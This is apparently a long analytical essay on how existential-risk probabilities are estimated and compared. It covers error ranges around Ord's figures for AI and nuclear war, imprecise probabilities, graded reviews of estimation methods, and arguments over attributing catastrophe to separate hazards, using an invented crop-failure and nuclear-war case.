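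A government might reject the policy because it doubts the policy would work or thinks the restrictions unjust, and neither reason implies any particular risk. At most, a decision shows that someone's probability is above or below some threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies that their threshold for optimism is near 0.015%.

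The threshold also depends on what is at stake. If the calculation includes all the people who might ever live, almost any probability above zero justifies almost any sacrifice to reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. Such a calculation supports the same action whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion, so the estimate has no real effect on the decision.

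### How much error a ranking can bear

The remaining defence is that a figure can be badly wrong and still be useful for comparing risks. Steven Stern distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to put risks in the right order. He sees no basis for thinking that Ord's figures are calibrated, but suggests reading them as a ranking. Whether the ranking holds depends on how large the errors might be.

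| | Ord's estimate | If wrong by up to a factor of 3 | If wrong by up to a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% | 3.3% to 30% | 0.1% to 100% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.03% to 0.3% | 0.001% to 10% |

The estimate for AI is 100 times the estimate for nuclear war, so AI is certain to be the larger risk only if neither estimate is wrong by more than a factor of 10, the square root of the ratio between them. With errors of up to a factor of 3, the lowest figure for AI is still about eleven times the highest for nuclear war. With errors of up to a factor of 100, the ranges overlap and nuclear war could be the larger risk by a factor of 100.

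| Comparison | Ratio of Ord's estimates | Largest error in each that keeps the order |
|---|---|---|
| AI and engineered pandemics | 3 | 1.7-fold |
| Engineered pandemics and nuclear war | 33 | 5.8-fold |
| AI and nuclear war | 100 | 10-fold |
| Nuclear war and asteroids | 1,000 | 32-fold |
| AI and asteroids | 100,000 | 316-fold |

Ord allows for errors of a factor of 3, but the disagreement among informed people suggests that the errors could be larger. His figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters' and 200 times James Fodor's, although theirs are for somewhat different outcomes. Errors of this size would still leave AI above asteroids in Ord's ranking, but they could put it below nuclear war, since Fodor's 0.05% for AI is lower than Ord's figure for nuclear war.

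The order of two risks can be uncertain and still probably be correct. Suppose that each figure has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 100 of the truth, that errors in either direction are equally likely, and that the two errors are independent. There would then be about an 88% chance that AI is the greater risk. If Ord overestimates every risk by the same factor, the order doesn't change.

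The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. On the same assumptions, the true ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk lies between about 0.15 and 67,000, with 90% confidence. A funder could reasonably treat Ord's table as a weak reason to look at AI first, but not as a good reason to spend a hundred times as much on AI as on nuclear risk.

### Intervals and imprecise probabilities

Giving a range is one way to avoid the false precision of a single number, but readers need to know what the range describes. One commenter on FRI's announcement remarked that the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median estimate of total extinction risk was narrow, with an upper end only twice the lower. Another explained that the interval covered only uncertainty about the median answer of people like those in the sample. It doesn't reflect how unsure each person was or how far the whole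 group might be from the truth.

A person can also spread their belief over several possible values of the risk and report the average, but this can be misleading. Someone who thinks that 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% are equally likely has an average of 2.2%, although the middle value is 0.1% and four of the five values are below the average. Bates makes this point in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* about catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. His best single estimate is 1.6%, but he prefers to show the whole distribution because an average doesn't show when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. The average is still the correct number for an expected-value calculation, so the highest values in the range largely determine the result.

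A person who uses imprecise probability gives a range as their credence, such as "between 0.1% and 30%", without claiming to know how likely each value in it is. They consider every probability in the range compatible with the evidence. This seems an honest description of what most people know about extinction from AI. A range can also distinguish someone who would say 1% after studying a long record from someone who would say 1% because nothing better came to mind.

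A wide range of probabilities can make it hard to choose between options. The usual rule is to prefer one option only if it does better under every probability in the range. Suppose two programmes cost the same and each would remove a tenth of the risk it addresses, one for AI and one for nuclear war. If Ord's figures may be wrong by a factor of 3, the AI programme is better across the whole range. If they may be wrong by a factor of 100, neither programme is better across the whole range, so the rule can't be used to choose between them.

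A funder could add a second rule, such as choosing the programme with the larger benefit in the worst case. That favours AI, whose lowest risk is 0.1%, compared with 0.001% for nuclear war. But those minimums are Ord's original figures divided by 100, so the rule restores the ranking that the ranges were supposed to call into question. Somebody also has to choose where each range ends, and there is rarely more evidence for the end points than for the single number.

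Using a range instead of a single number also makes it harder to learn from evidence. Suppose someone's range for a claim about AI runs from 0.001% to 50%, and they then find evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, their new range runs from 0.01% to 91%, so strong evidence has made it wider. Ranges are also difficult to score, because someone who always answers "between 0 and 100%" is never wrong.

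Karger recommends a more modest use of ranges, in which the decision-maker works through the same decision once with the experts' figures and once with the superforecasters'. If the choice stays the same, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. If it changes, as it did in Clancy's study of scientific progress, the decision-maker should be less confident in the result. Both groups could be wrong in the same direction, so it makes sense to test figures outside their range too.

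Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position. They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who objected to their treatment of uncertainty accepted this but wanted policies to do well if the risk is high, too. People can support a policy that meets both conditions without agreeing on an estimate. A ban on developing the most advanced AI would almost certainly fail the first condition, and doing nothing would fail the second, so the dispute over the estimates still matters for those choices.

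## Grading the method with the field's own reviews

Specialists in catastrophic risk were criticising these estimates years before the dispute over AI policy. The critics who reviewed the methods wanted researchers to keep producing estimates and to improve them.

### Tonn and Stiefel's seven methods

By 2013 several researchers and commissions had called the risk of human extinction high. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) concluded in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* that none of these estimates came from a rigorous method suited to the subject. This does not show whether the estimates were too high or too low. Tonn and Stiefel then compared four established methods with three new ones.

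The established methods were:

- **Simple elicitation:** a person reflects on everything he or she knows and names a probability.
- **Whole-evidence Bayesian assessment:** the assessor divides the danger into threats that can't coincide, estimates each one and combines the results.
- **Evidential reasoning:** the assessor states how far each piece of evidence supports survival or extinction, and a formula combines these judgements.
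- **Bayesian networks:** the assessor maps how events affect one another and gives each a conditional probability.

The new methods were:

- **Environmental scanning:** the assessor lists the conditions that could contribute to extinction and searches existing knowledge for signs of them.
- **Extinction scenarios:** the assessor imagines ways humanity could die out until no new ones come to mind, then judges what proportion of possible futures they make up.
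- **Possible-worlds modelling:** a computer adds up the risk over a very large number of paths to extinction.

Evidential reasoning is the least familiar of these. In an example from Beard and colleagues, someone thinks that people's ability to adapt gives 30% support to humanity surviving another 1,000 years and 10% to its dying out. The other 60% stays unassigned, because this evidence doesn't settle the question. A reader who rejects one piece of evidence can remove it and recalculate.

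Tonn and Stiefel used nine criteria. Two were the effort required of the people giving probabilities and of those running the method. Two covered the method's ability to represent extinction itself and to include scientific estimates of the events leading to it. The others were transparency, acceptance by academics, credibility and usefulness to policymakers, ease of explanation to non-experts, and accuracy on other subjects.

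They recommended using all the methods rather than ranking them, and having a panel of experts make an overall assessment from the results. Beard and colleagues objected that this would blend very different perspectives into one, lose some of what each offered, and cost so much that researchers might not start. The panel's final answer would also be a simple elicitation, though a much better informed one than usual.

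### Ten methods graded on four criteria

The 2020 review by Beard and colleagues reports 67 claims in one place and 66 sources in another. A "source" here is an entry in their list, not a publication. The Oxford conference survey of 2008, for example, has five entries because it gave figures for several hazards.

*Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* (Rowe and Beard 2018), an earlier working paper by two of the three reviewers, describes how they looked for estimates. They started from three existing catalogues of writing on existential risk, then followed citations and asked colleagues. This suits a review of what the field cites, but it may miss estimates the field has overlooked. Beard worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and so counts as outside effective altruism but with ties to it.

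The 2020 review uses four criteria:

- **Rigour:** whether the method draws on a wide range of evidence, turns it into a judgement in a suitable way and can take in new information.
- **Uncertainty:** whether it lets people state how unsure they are, avoids hiding or compounding errors, and helps them overcome bias.
- **Accessibility:** whether a small research group has the time and skill to use it.
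- **Utility:** whether the results are credible, help people set priorities and show how to manage the risk.

The grades run from Very Low to High. An asterisk marks a grade of which the reviewers were less sure.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Utility | Accessibility | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | High | Existential risk as a whole |
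| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | Low | High | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space, particle physics, asteroids |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* | Nuclear war, AI |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Medium* | Low | None |
| Large-scale models, adapted | High | High | High | Very Low | Asteroids, climate, pandemics |
| Individual opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | Low | High | Existential risk as a whole, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
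| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Low | Medium* | AI, nuclear war, existential risk as a whole |
| Weighted surveys | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low | None |
| Structured elicitation | High/Medium | Medium* | Medium* | Low | Pandemics, nuclear war, existential risk as a whole |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Low | Medium* | Existential risk as a whole |

Large-scale models get the best grades. Researchers have adapted models of influenza to estimate the effects of a modern Spanish flu, and climate models to estimate the chance of extreme warming. Few groups have the skill to do this well. The climate models were not built to study catastrophes, so a catastrophic result is an outlier, and scientists disagree about whether to treat it as a warning or a fault in the model. Beard and colleagues are sceptical of people who change one part of a respected model because they think it is wrong,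 then announce a new result.

Bayesian networks do better than fault trees because they can represent events that influence each other. Extrapolation gets low grades because different analysts can reach very different answers from the same record. The reviewers add that extrapolation seems most useful to people who are overconfident about how objective the record is, which they call "potentially dangerous".

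Weighted surveys usually favour experts who do well on test questions, a doubtful guide to skill at forecasting extinction. Organisers can instead ask the same question twice and give more weight to people whose answers stay the same. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall did something similar in a study of sea-level rise, asking experts again two years later without letting them consult their first answers. But an expert may change an answer because it was a guess or because new evidence has come in, and organisers can't tell which from the test.

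In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price reflects what traders believe. A contract on extinction would never pay out. The forecasting site Metaculus, which Beard and colleagues class as a prediction market, could only ask its users to answer such a question "in good faith". In February 2018, the median forecast from 96 participants was a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading something that would be valuable in a disaster, such as a place in a survival shelter. Ord has suggested markets on near misses, such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon, because these markets could pay out normally.

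The reviewers conclude that no method wins, since each has at least one grade of Low or worse. Their table grades fault trees the same as opinion surveys on three criteria and higher on utility, which doesn't fit their claim that simple models and opinion surveys do best among the more accessible methods.

### How reliable the grades are

Rowe and Beard had published a table of grades two years earlier. Its criteria were similar, with "simplicity" in place of accessibility and "ease of communicating and using results" in place of utility. Several grades then changed a great deal:

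| Method | Rigour, 2018 | Rigour, 2020 | Uncertainty, 2018 | Uncertainty, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Individual opinion | Low | Low/Medium | High | Very Low |
| Surveys weighted by test questions | High | Low/Medium | High | Low |
| Delphi or structured elicitation | High | High/Medium | High | Medium |

Changed definitions explain part of this. In 2018 a method could earn a high grade for uncertainty by producing an answer when evidence was scarce, which is easy for methods that rely on opinion. In 2020 the method also had to help people notice their biases. The 2018 grade for rigour depended mainly on how arbitrary the result was, which favours methods that start from data.

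The grades are therefore informal judgements, as the reviewers say, and the reasons behind them deserve more weight than the grades themselves. A single grade also hides differences between hazards. Rowe and Beard wrote that historical records are extremely useful for natural events whose frequency is easy to determine, but may be worse than useless for risks that people create. So extrapolation probably deserves a higher grade than Low for asteroids and a lower one for AI.

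### Opinion, and weak figures that survive

Thirty of the 66 entries (about 45%), including every one on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. The reviewers objected to how people had collected these opinions, but not to the use of opinion itself, because many sciences use expert opinion successfully where evidence is scarce.

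According to research the reviewers cite, most people can learn to judge how confident they should be after a few hours of training with free tools. Few of those who published estimates mentioned such training. They tended to give a precise figure and hedge it with vague language instead of giving a range. Most people who ran surveys paid little attention to who took part or how uncertain the results were, though the reviewers named the first AI Impacts survey as an exception.

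Beard and colleagues also found that researchers kept repeating poor estimates when better ones existed. R. W. Decker's 1990 estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is widely cited in existential-risk studies, but it is higher than most others, and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. The 2008 conference survey's organisers told readers to treat it with caution, yet a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, used the survey as the only source for its estimate of unknown risks.

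The reviewers attribute much of this to reputation. A researcher who admits uncertainty may seem less credible, and one who shows every step gives critics something to attack. The reviewers also suspect that people accept a famous person's number more readily than a group's. Reviewers can also make mistakes, as when Beard and colleagues describe Rees's even odds on the survival of present civilisation as an estimate of human extinction.

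### Baum's reply

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied to the review in 2020. As he explains in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, any such probability depends on how much harm counts as existential. Beard and colleagues set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation, while other authors set it at extinction. For a single hazard, the calculation has two parts:

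P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(harm reaches the threshold | event)

The second part is a separate problem because it depends on how well survivors cope. The 2015 Global Challenges report, by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, shows how much this can matter. It gave one probability for an event severe enough that it could start a chain leading to permanent collapse or extinction, and another for that final outcome. Rowe and Beard list both probabilities, and the last column below is calculated from them.

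| Hazard | Event that could start the chain | Permanent collapse or extinction | Implied chance that the first leads to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, 100 years | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pandemic, 100 years | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Climate change, 200 years | 5% | 0.01% | 1 in 500 |
| Asteroid impact, 100 years | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1 in 77 |

The first three hazards have the same probability in the first column but differ by a factor of up to 100 in the second. The figures are weak because, as Beard and colleagues complain, the report had no transparent method for reaching them. But anyone who quoted its 5% for a pandemic as the chance of an existential catastrophe would overstate the report's own estimate of that chance by a factor of 50,000.

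Baum also noticed that the methods with good grades for rigour, uncertainty and utility had bad grades for accessibility. One can check this by counting Very Low as 0, Low as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3, with split grades halfway between. Adding the numbers for the first three criteria gives each method a quality score out of 9.

| Accessibility | Methods | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| High | Analytical arguments, extrapolation, individual opinion | 1.8 |
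| Medium | Fault trees, opinion surveys, prediction markets | 4.3 |
| Low | Bayesian networks, weighted surveys, structured elicitation | 5.8 |
| Very Low | Large-scale models | 9 |

Better analysis usually takes more work, but weighted surveys are the exception. They take more work than ordinary surveys and score lower, at only 3.5.

Baum argues that a numerical risk estimate matters only if it could affect a decision. If a precaution has no drawbacks, people should take it whether the risk is large or small. Officials also make many important decisions without any estimate, and often learn more from the analysis behind a number than from the number itself. For example, a fault tree may show them which failure to prevent even if they distrust the overall probability it gives.

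Baum's test can also show when further research would be wasted. The $100 billion AI policy considered earlier was worth its cost on both the experts' and the superforecasters' figures. A study that only established which group was right would therefore not change the decision on whether to adopt it, though it might change a decision about a much more expensive policy.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, broadly agreed with Baum. They accepted that rigorous methods are harder to use, but replied that the field could easily improve both rigor and ease of use. Their first article had already given the examples that writing down one's assumptions takes little time and may make it easier to reach an answer, and that an hour's training in probability noticeably improved forecasts in one study.

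They also pointed out that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can include a value judgement. Whether humanity has lost most of its prospects, for instance, depends partly on what one thinks those prospects were worth, whereas whether fewer than 5,000 people are alive is a question of fact.

Last, they argued that how good a claim needs to be depends on its context. Rowe and Beard had distinguished three uses for a probability. Predicting a catastrophe or weighing costs against benefits requires an accurate figure. Choosing between two risks may require only their order, and getting different groups to work together may require only a bound that everyone accepts. Problems arise when people apply a figure produced for one use to another, as they did with the Stern Review's discount rate.

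### Two published figures compared

The reviewers' criteria can help a reader who has only a figure and its source. Two such figures are Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI, and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's estimate of a 0.9% yearly chance that the United States or Russia launches nuclear missiles by mistake.

| | Ord on AI | Barrett and colleagues on mistaken launch |
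|---|---|---|
| Method | Individual opinion | Fault tree |
| Rigour | Low/Medium | Medium |
| Uncertainty | Very Low | Low |
| Accessibility | High | Medium |
| Utility | Low | Medium |
| Reasoning shown | Two factors, 50% and 20%, the second his own judgement | Every step, with the range assumed for each input |
| Range given | A factor of 3 either way | 0.02% to 7% a year, with 90% confidence |
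| Harm covered | Existential catastrophe | Nuclear launch |

The fault tree gets better grades on everything except accessibility. Fault trees are graded Low for uncertainty, but Barrett and colleagues varied their inputs and reported the spread, which strengthens their case. The 2020 review lists Barrett and Baum's work on nuclear war among the field's good examples. Ord's figure also deserves a little more credit than a bare opinion, since readers can replace his 20% with their own number.

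But the better-grade figure covers only mistaken launches. At a constant 0.9% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 60%. Converting this to an existential risk requires the chance that such a war permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Ord's figures for full-scale nuclear war (5%) and for an existential catastrophe resulting from it (0.1%) imply a chance of about 2%. Multiplying 60% by 2% gives 1.2%, twelve times Ord's own figure for nuclear war. Using the ends of the interval instead of the median gives a range of 0.04% to 2%.

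So the careful model covers only the first part of Baum's formula, and the second part is still one philosopher's opinion. A reader could reasonably trust Barrett and colleagues more on the risk of a mistaken launch without having a much better estimate of existential risk.

The grades also don't distinguish between two estimates made with the same method. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working on transmissible influenza had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier, using the same simple model, concluded that an infection would escape and spread less than once in 33 billion years. A reader has to compare their inputs to judge between them. Fouchier's result depends on several safety measures working as he assumed, and even a very small chance that he was wrong about them would outweigh the risk he calculated.

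### Which recommendations people have tried

None of these reviewers shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the numbers are too unreliable for policy. Tonn and Stiefel proposed ways to produce better estimates, and Baum builds risk models. Beard and colleagues consider quantification imperative and mainly recommended using structured elicitation more, especially for AI.

Researchers have since tried this. In 2020 Beard and colleagues wrote that no superforecasters had attempted to predict human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and experts do so in teams, but few participants changed their minds. The 2025 Delphi study of AI risks was another attempt, though its threshold for a catastrophe was far below the existential level. Neither project followed Tonn and Stiefel's plan to run every method and give a panel all the results.

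The tournament's lack of agreement is not clear evidence against the recommendation. Bamber and Aspinall had found that structured elicitation can measure experts' uncertainty but can't remove it. Rowe and Beard describe a Delphi study of hepatitis C in which the experts never reached a consensus. Public-health researchers may count that as a failure, but Rowe and Beard thought such a result could be useful in existential-risk studies, where people often overstate their confidence.

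Carlsmith followed another recommendation in his 2021 argument about AI by giving a probability for each premise, so that critics could substitute their own. The reviewers also wanted authors to say how good the evidence for each probability is, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. The IPCC called 1983–2012 "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the northern hemisphere for 1,400 years, meaning a probability of at least 66%, and stated "medium confidence" in this finding. Under this system, an estimate for asteroids might be labeled high confidence and one for AI low confidence. Ord's table has no such labels, and he allows for the same error, a factor of 3, in both estimates.

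## Deciding whether risk can be divided among separate sources

Most published estimates treat existential risk as the sum of separate hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI. Some specialists expect a civilisation to fail because several things go wrong together, and they object that estimating each hazard separately leaves out much of the danger.

### Objections to a table of hazards

*Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp, starts with how existential risk is defined. Bostrom's definition refers to the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential, and a later one to the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value. Neither specifies how large the loss must be, or how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. Two analysts could agree on everything that would follow a nuclear war and still disagree about whether it counts as an existential catastrophe,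 so neither could replicate the other's estimate.

Another difficulty with Ord's definition is that a value judgement determines which futures count before anyone estimates a probability. Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can list the threats to that potential without already having some view of it. For example, Ord counts an unrecovered collapse as existential, and they take such a collapse to mean a permanent return to life without agriculture. Someone who cares most about technical progress would agree with him, but someone who cares more about freedom or equality might not.

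Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the likelihood of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of different futures. Precise thresholds would help, but perhaps less than hoped, since the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament shared a precise definition of extinction and their estimates still differed sixfold.

Cremer and Kemp's main objection to Ord's table is that it separates direct risks, which have their own rows, from risk factors such as great-power war, which don't. They argue that nobody understands society well enough to draw this line. Economists struggle to forecast GDP even a year ahead, and historians can't say whether a single global catastrophe would permanently change humanity's course.

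In practice, they argue, a hazard counts as direct if someone can tell a fairly complete story about how it kills everyone. This favours speculative hazards such as AI over climate change, because there are fewer data to contradict the story. Ord himself called the case for AI the most speculative case for a major risk in his book. Cremer and Kemp warn that researchers who look for one hazard that kills everybody "will end up writing science fiction". This is a good reason to distrust the ranking, but it doesn't show that the speculative risks are small, because an estimate based on scarce data can be too low as easily as too high.

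They would ask how much something raises the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable the world is at the time, instead of whether it "is an existential risk". The first question is more useful for policy, but its answer is still a probability.

Cremer and Kemp are wary of probabilities too. They see no way to check the accuracy of Ord's figures, and they fear that numbers look scientific to the public even when the method isn't. Calculating an expected value also requires putting a value on the future, so a personal moral view can end up looking like an objective result. They suggest setting a minimum level of plausibility so that very unlikely events don't attract attention merely because the stakes are enormous.

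Yet they themselves contrast Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 with the much lower figures for natural hazards, and ask why a field that blames new technology for most of the danger so rarely considers stopping it. They attribute these figures to other people, so they aren't contradicting themselves, but their argument would be much weaker without some estimate of where the risk comes from.

### A crop failure that ends in nuclear war

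An invented case shows how hard it can be to assign a catastrophe to one source. Two neighbouring countries have nuclear weapons, share several rivers and import much of their grain. Suppose the following probabilities hold for the next century:

- There is a 40% chance that harvests fail badly in both countries. Without climate change it would be 20%.
- If they fail, there is a 10% chance that the crisis leads to nuclear war.
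- If there is a war, there is a 2% chance that it becomes an existential catastrophe, roughly the proportion implied by Ord's figures.

The existential risk from this route is 40% × 10% × 2% = 0.08%. Without climate change it would be 0.04%. The share that belongs to climate change depends on the accounting rule:

| Rule | Climate change | Nuclear weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the last cause | 0% | 100% | 100% |
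| Count only the first cause | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Count what would disappear without each cause | 50% | 100% | 150% |
| Average over both orders of removal | 25% | 75% | 100% |

The second rule attributes too much of the risk to climate change, because half of the harvest failures would have happened anyway. The last rule, which economists call the Shapley value, removes the two causes one after the other and averages each cause's effect over both orders. If climate change is removed first, the risk falls by 0.04 percentage points. If nuclear weapons are removed first, the whole risk disappears, and removing climate change lowers it no further. The average for climate change is 0.02 points, a quarter of the total.

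All the rules use the same facts and probabilities. But if a funder divided $100 million in proportion to the shares, climate work could receive nothing, $25 million, $33 million or all of it, depending on the rule.

Ord's table roughly follows the first rule, since its climate change row leaves out climate change's effects as a risk factor. His estimate for great-power war follows the third, because he asked how much of the total risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight. Both rules are legitimate, but only the third shows how much good solving a problem would do.

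But the third rule's figures can't be shares of the risk, because their sum grows as the analyst lists more causes. Suppose larger grain reserves would cut the chance of war after a harvest failure from 10% to 4%. By this rule, small reserves then account for 60% of the risk, and the three causes add up to 210%.

Even "climate change" combines several causes. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, point out that a small number of companies extract the fossil fuels behind most carbon dioxide emissions. The economy makes this extraction highly profitable, and the demand comes from billions of people with limited choices. All these descriptions are true, and each suggests a different remedy.

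### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Researchers who study disasters usually divide a risk by the conditions that produce it. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a reprint of a 2018 paper, apply this approach to existential risk:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes them likely to fail under pressure. A city is vulnerable to earthquakes if its buildings would collapse in one. Exposure is the extent to which the hazard and the weakness meet, so the city is exposed if it stands in an earthquake zone.

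In the invented case, drought is the hazard, small grain reserves and mutual distrust are vulnerabilities, and dependence on the same rivers is an exposure. Liu and colleagues call such slow, tangled routes to disaster "boring apocalypses", because no single event in them has to look catastrophic. They accept that some hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the region around Earth uninhabitable, are so large that vulnerability hardly matters. But they claim that a hazard of that size, though enough to cause an existential catastrophe, isn't necessary for one. They don't think the field has listed the wrong hazards.

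The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also considers the risk from people's responses. In the invented case, grain exporters might ban sales and make the shortage worse. Cremer and Kemp, who want the field to learn from the IPCC and from disaster research, give the example of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. If a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long enough, the planet would warm very quickly. This danger combines a remedy with an unrelated disaster, so no row in a table of hazards describes it.

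Measures against one risk can also increase another. Bostrom has argued that worldwide surveillance might be needed to stop individuals from using very destructive technologies. Cremer and Kemp reply that an authoritarian government could take over such a system. A measure that reduced the risk from engineered pandemics might therefore increase the risk of a permanent dystopia, which Ord includes among "other anthropogenic risks".

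Interactions between risks don't always make the outcome worse. Gideon Futerman studies the risks of spraying particles into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In his talk *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* (2022), he described early findings on what would happen if a nuclear war interrupted the spraying. He said it was very unclear that the interruption would make the war's effects worse, and he thought the spraying would probably make them slightly milder.

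Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are unavoidable parts of being human, such as the need for food. Others come from a failure to act, careless action or a deliberate choice. A country that keeps its missiles ready to launch on warning has chosen to accept a vulnerability because it believes this deters enemies. This classification is more useful to lawyers and officials than a list of hazards because it suggests which vulnerabilities could be changed and by whom.

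But the categories are no more distinct than Ord's. Liu and colleagues list AI as a hazard, an intended vulnerability and an indirect exposure. Cremer and Kemp concede that any categorisation of risks will be at least partly arbitrary, so a classification should be judged by whether it helps someone make a decision.

The formula is also hard to calculate with. It implies that halving any one factor halves the risk, which is true only if the factors don't affect each other. In the invented case they do, because a war would destroy grain stores and leave both countries more vulnerable to the next drought. Vulnerability also has no obvious unit. An analyst could treat it as the chance of disaster once the hazard has struck, but the formula then becomes the familiar multiplication of steps, which also requires conditional probabilities.

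### Critical systems and how failures spread

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues propose another way to describe a scenario. They ask which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people don't prevent or contain it. According to the 2024 reprint, the paper has provided a framework for much of the research at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

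They note that a regional crop failure would fall far short of a global catastrophe unless something spread the damage. In the invented case, the nuclear war does this:

| | Before the war | After the war |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical system** | Food supply in two countries | Food supply worldwide |
| **How failure spreads** | Grain markets and the conflict itself | Smoke that blocks sunlight |
| **Failed prevention** | Small reserves, poor diplomacy | No way to produce enough food without sunlight |

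The food supply fails at both the beginning and the end of this catastrophe, although Ord's table would put all of it under nuclear war. Avin and colleagues point out that an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption could also block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Methods of producing food without sunlight would help after any of the three, so they may deserve more attention than people who study each hazard separately would give them.

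Avin and colleagues sorted eight scenarios by the system affected and the way the damage spreads. They did not add the reasons prevention might fail to their table, because each scenario would then split into many. For example, a pandemic that begins because nobody monitored animal diseases calls for different precautions from one that begins with a laboratory accident. Making a classification more realistic therefore adds entries and makes it harder to fill in.

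Existing disaster policy offers only partial help. The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, a United Nations agreement that 187 countries adopted in 2015, takes account of many human causes of vulnerability, but governments developed it mainly for natural disasters. Avin and colleagues consider the usual emphasis on recovery and compensation inadequate for a catastrophe that leaves little time to react and no second chance.

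Arnscheidt and colleagues, who include Luke Kemp, go further than Liu and colleagues by placing most hazards inside the system as well. The world economy produces climate change and dangerous weapons, as well as the trade and transport networks that spread the damage. They contrast such a system with a jet engine, which is complicated but predictable if one understands its parts. In a food system or an economy, small changes can have large effects, and a failure in one part can set off failures elsewhere.

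They avoid the term "existential risk" because using it requires judging which outcomes are as bad as extinction. Instead, they write about extinction, collapse and global catastrophe. Two of the co-authors, Anders Sandberg and S. J. Beard, have also worked on numerical estimates, so researchers can take an interest in complex systems and still use probabilities.

### Climate change and failures that coincide

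Ord argues in *The Precipice* that one catastrophe is more likely than two or more at the same time. Kemp and colleagues challenge this reasoning in *Climate Endgame* (2022). According to Futerman's summary of the paper, climate change could strain food, water and economies at once, and failures in these systems could reinforce one another until whole societies broke down.

A shared cause can make crises coincide far more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose that severe food, water and financial crises each occur in 10% of years. If they are independent, all three coincide in 0.1% of years. Now suppose that one year in ten is exceptionally hot, and that each crisis has a 50% chance of occurring in a hot year and about a 5.6% chance in any other. Each crisis still occurs in 10% of years overall, so an analyst who studied each one alone would see no difference between the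 two cases. But all three now coincide in about 1.3% of years, nearly 13 times as often.

Futerman also cites *Climate Endgame* for the point that there is very little research on extreme warming and its consequences. If that is right, a low estimate of the danger may reflect a lack of studies, though this doesn't mean the danger is high. He says the paper's contribution is to describe scenarios that researchers should investigate, and he reports no probability from it.

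John Halstead, whose report on climate risk Futerman criticises in the talk, replied in the comments. He wrote that published estimates of the total cost of climate change typically find that it would make GDP 1–5% lower than in a world without it, and that people would still be better off than they are today. Futerman doubted that such research can rule out a large contribution from climate change to existential risk, because it may omit important parts of a complex system.

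Futerman is right that a model of average economic losses is weak evidence about a rare collapse. But he holds that, for existential risk, claiming something is not a danger requires more evidence than claiming it plausibly could be. If applied consistently, this standard would put many problems on the list of possible existential dangers, from antibiotic resistance to bad banking rules, since each could plausibly contribute to a cascade. Someone would then need a way to tell the large contributors from the small ones.

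### Ord's defence of simple models

Ord also replied to Futerman's talk, agreeing that the field needs both approaches. He said that he starts with the simplest model and adds complexity only to fix a glaring fault. A more complex model may be more accurate, but it is harder to use and explain, and may fit past events too closely to predict new ones. He was happy to wait for important results from people who prefer complex models.

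Another commenter cited Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who studied how well island nations would survive various disasters. They found that New Zealand produces plenty of food but depends on road transport to distribute it. The country has closed its only oil refinery. This weakness would matter in any disaster that stopped fuel imports, but someone who studied one hazard at a time might have missed it.

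Ord's estimates for risk factors allow for interactions to some extent, but including these effects doesn't have to change which risk he ranks first. His highest guess for climate change as a risk factor, 1%, is a tenth of his figure for AI. A critic who wants to rank climate change first must therefore argue that the interactions are far larger than Ord thinks, or that his figure for AI is far too high. Cremer and Kemp's objections to speculative hazards support the second argument better than the first.

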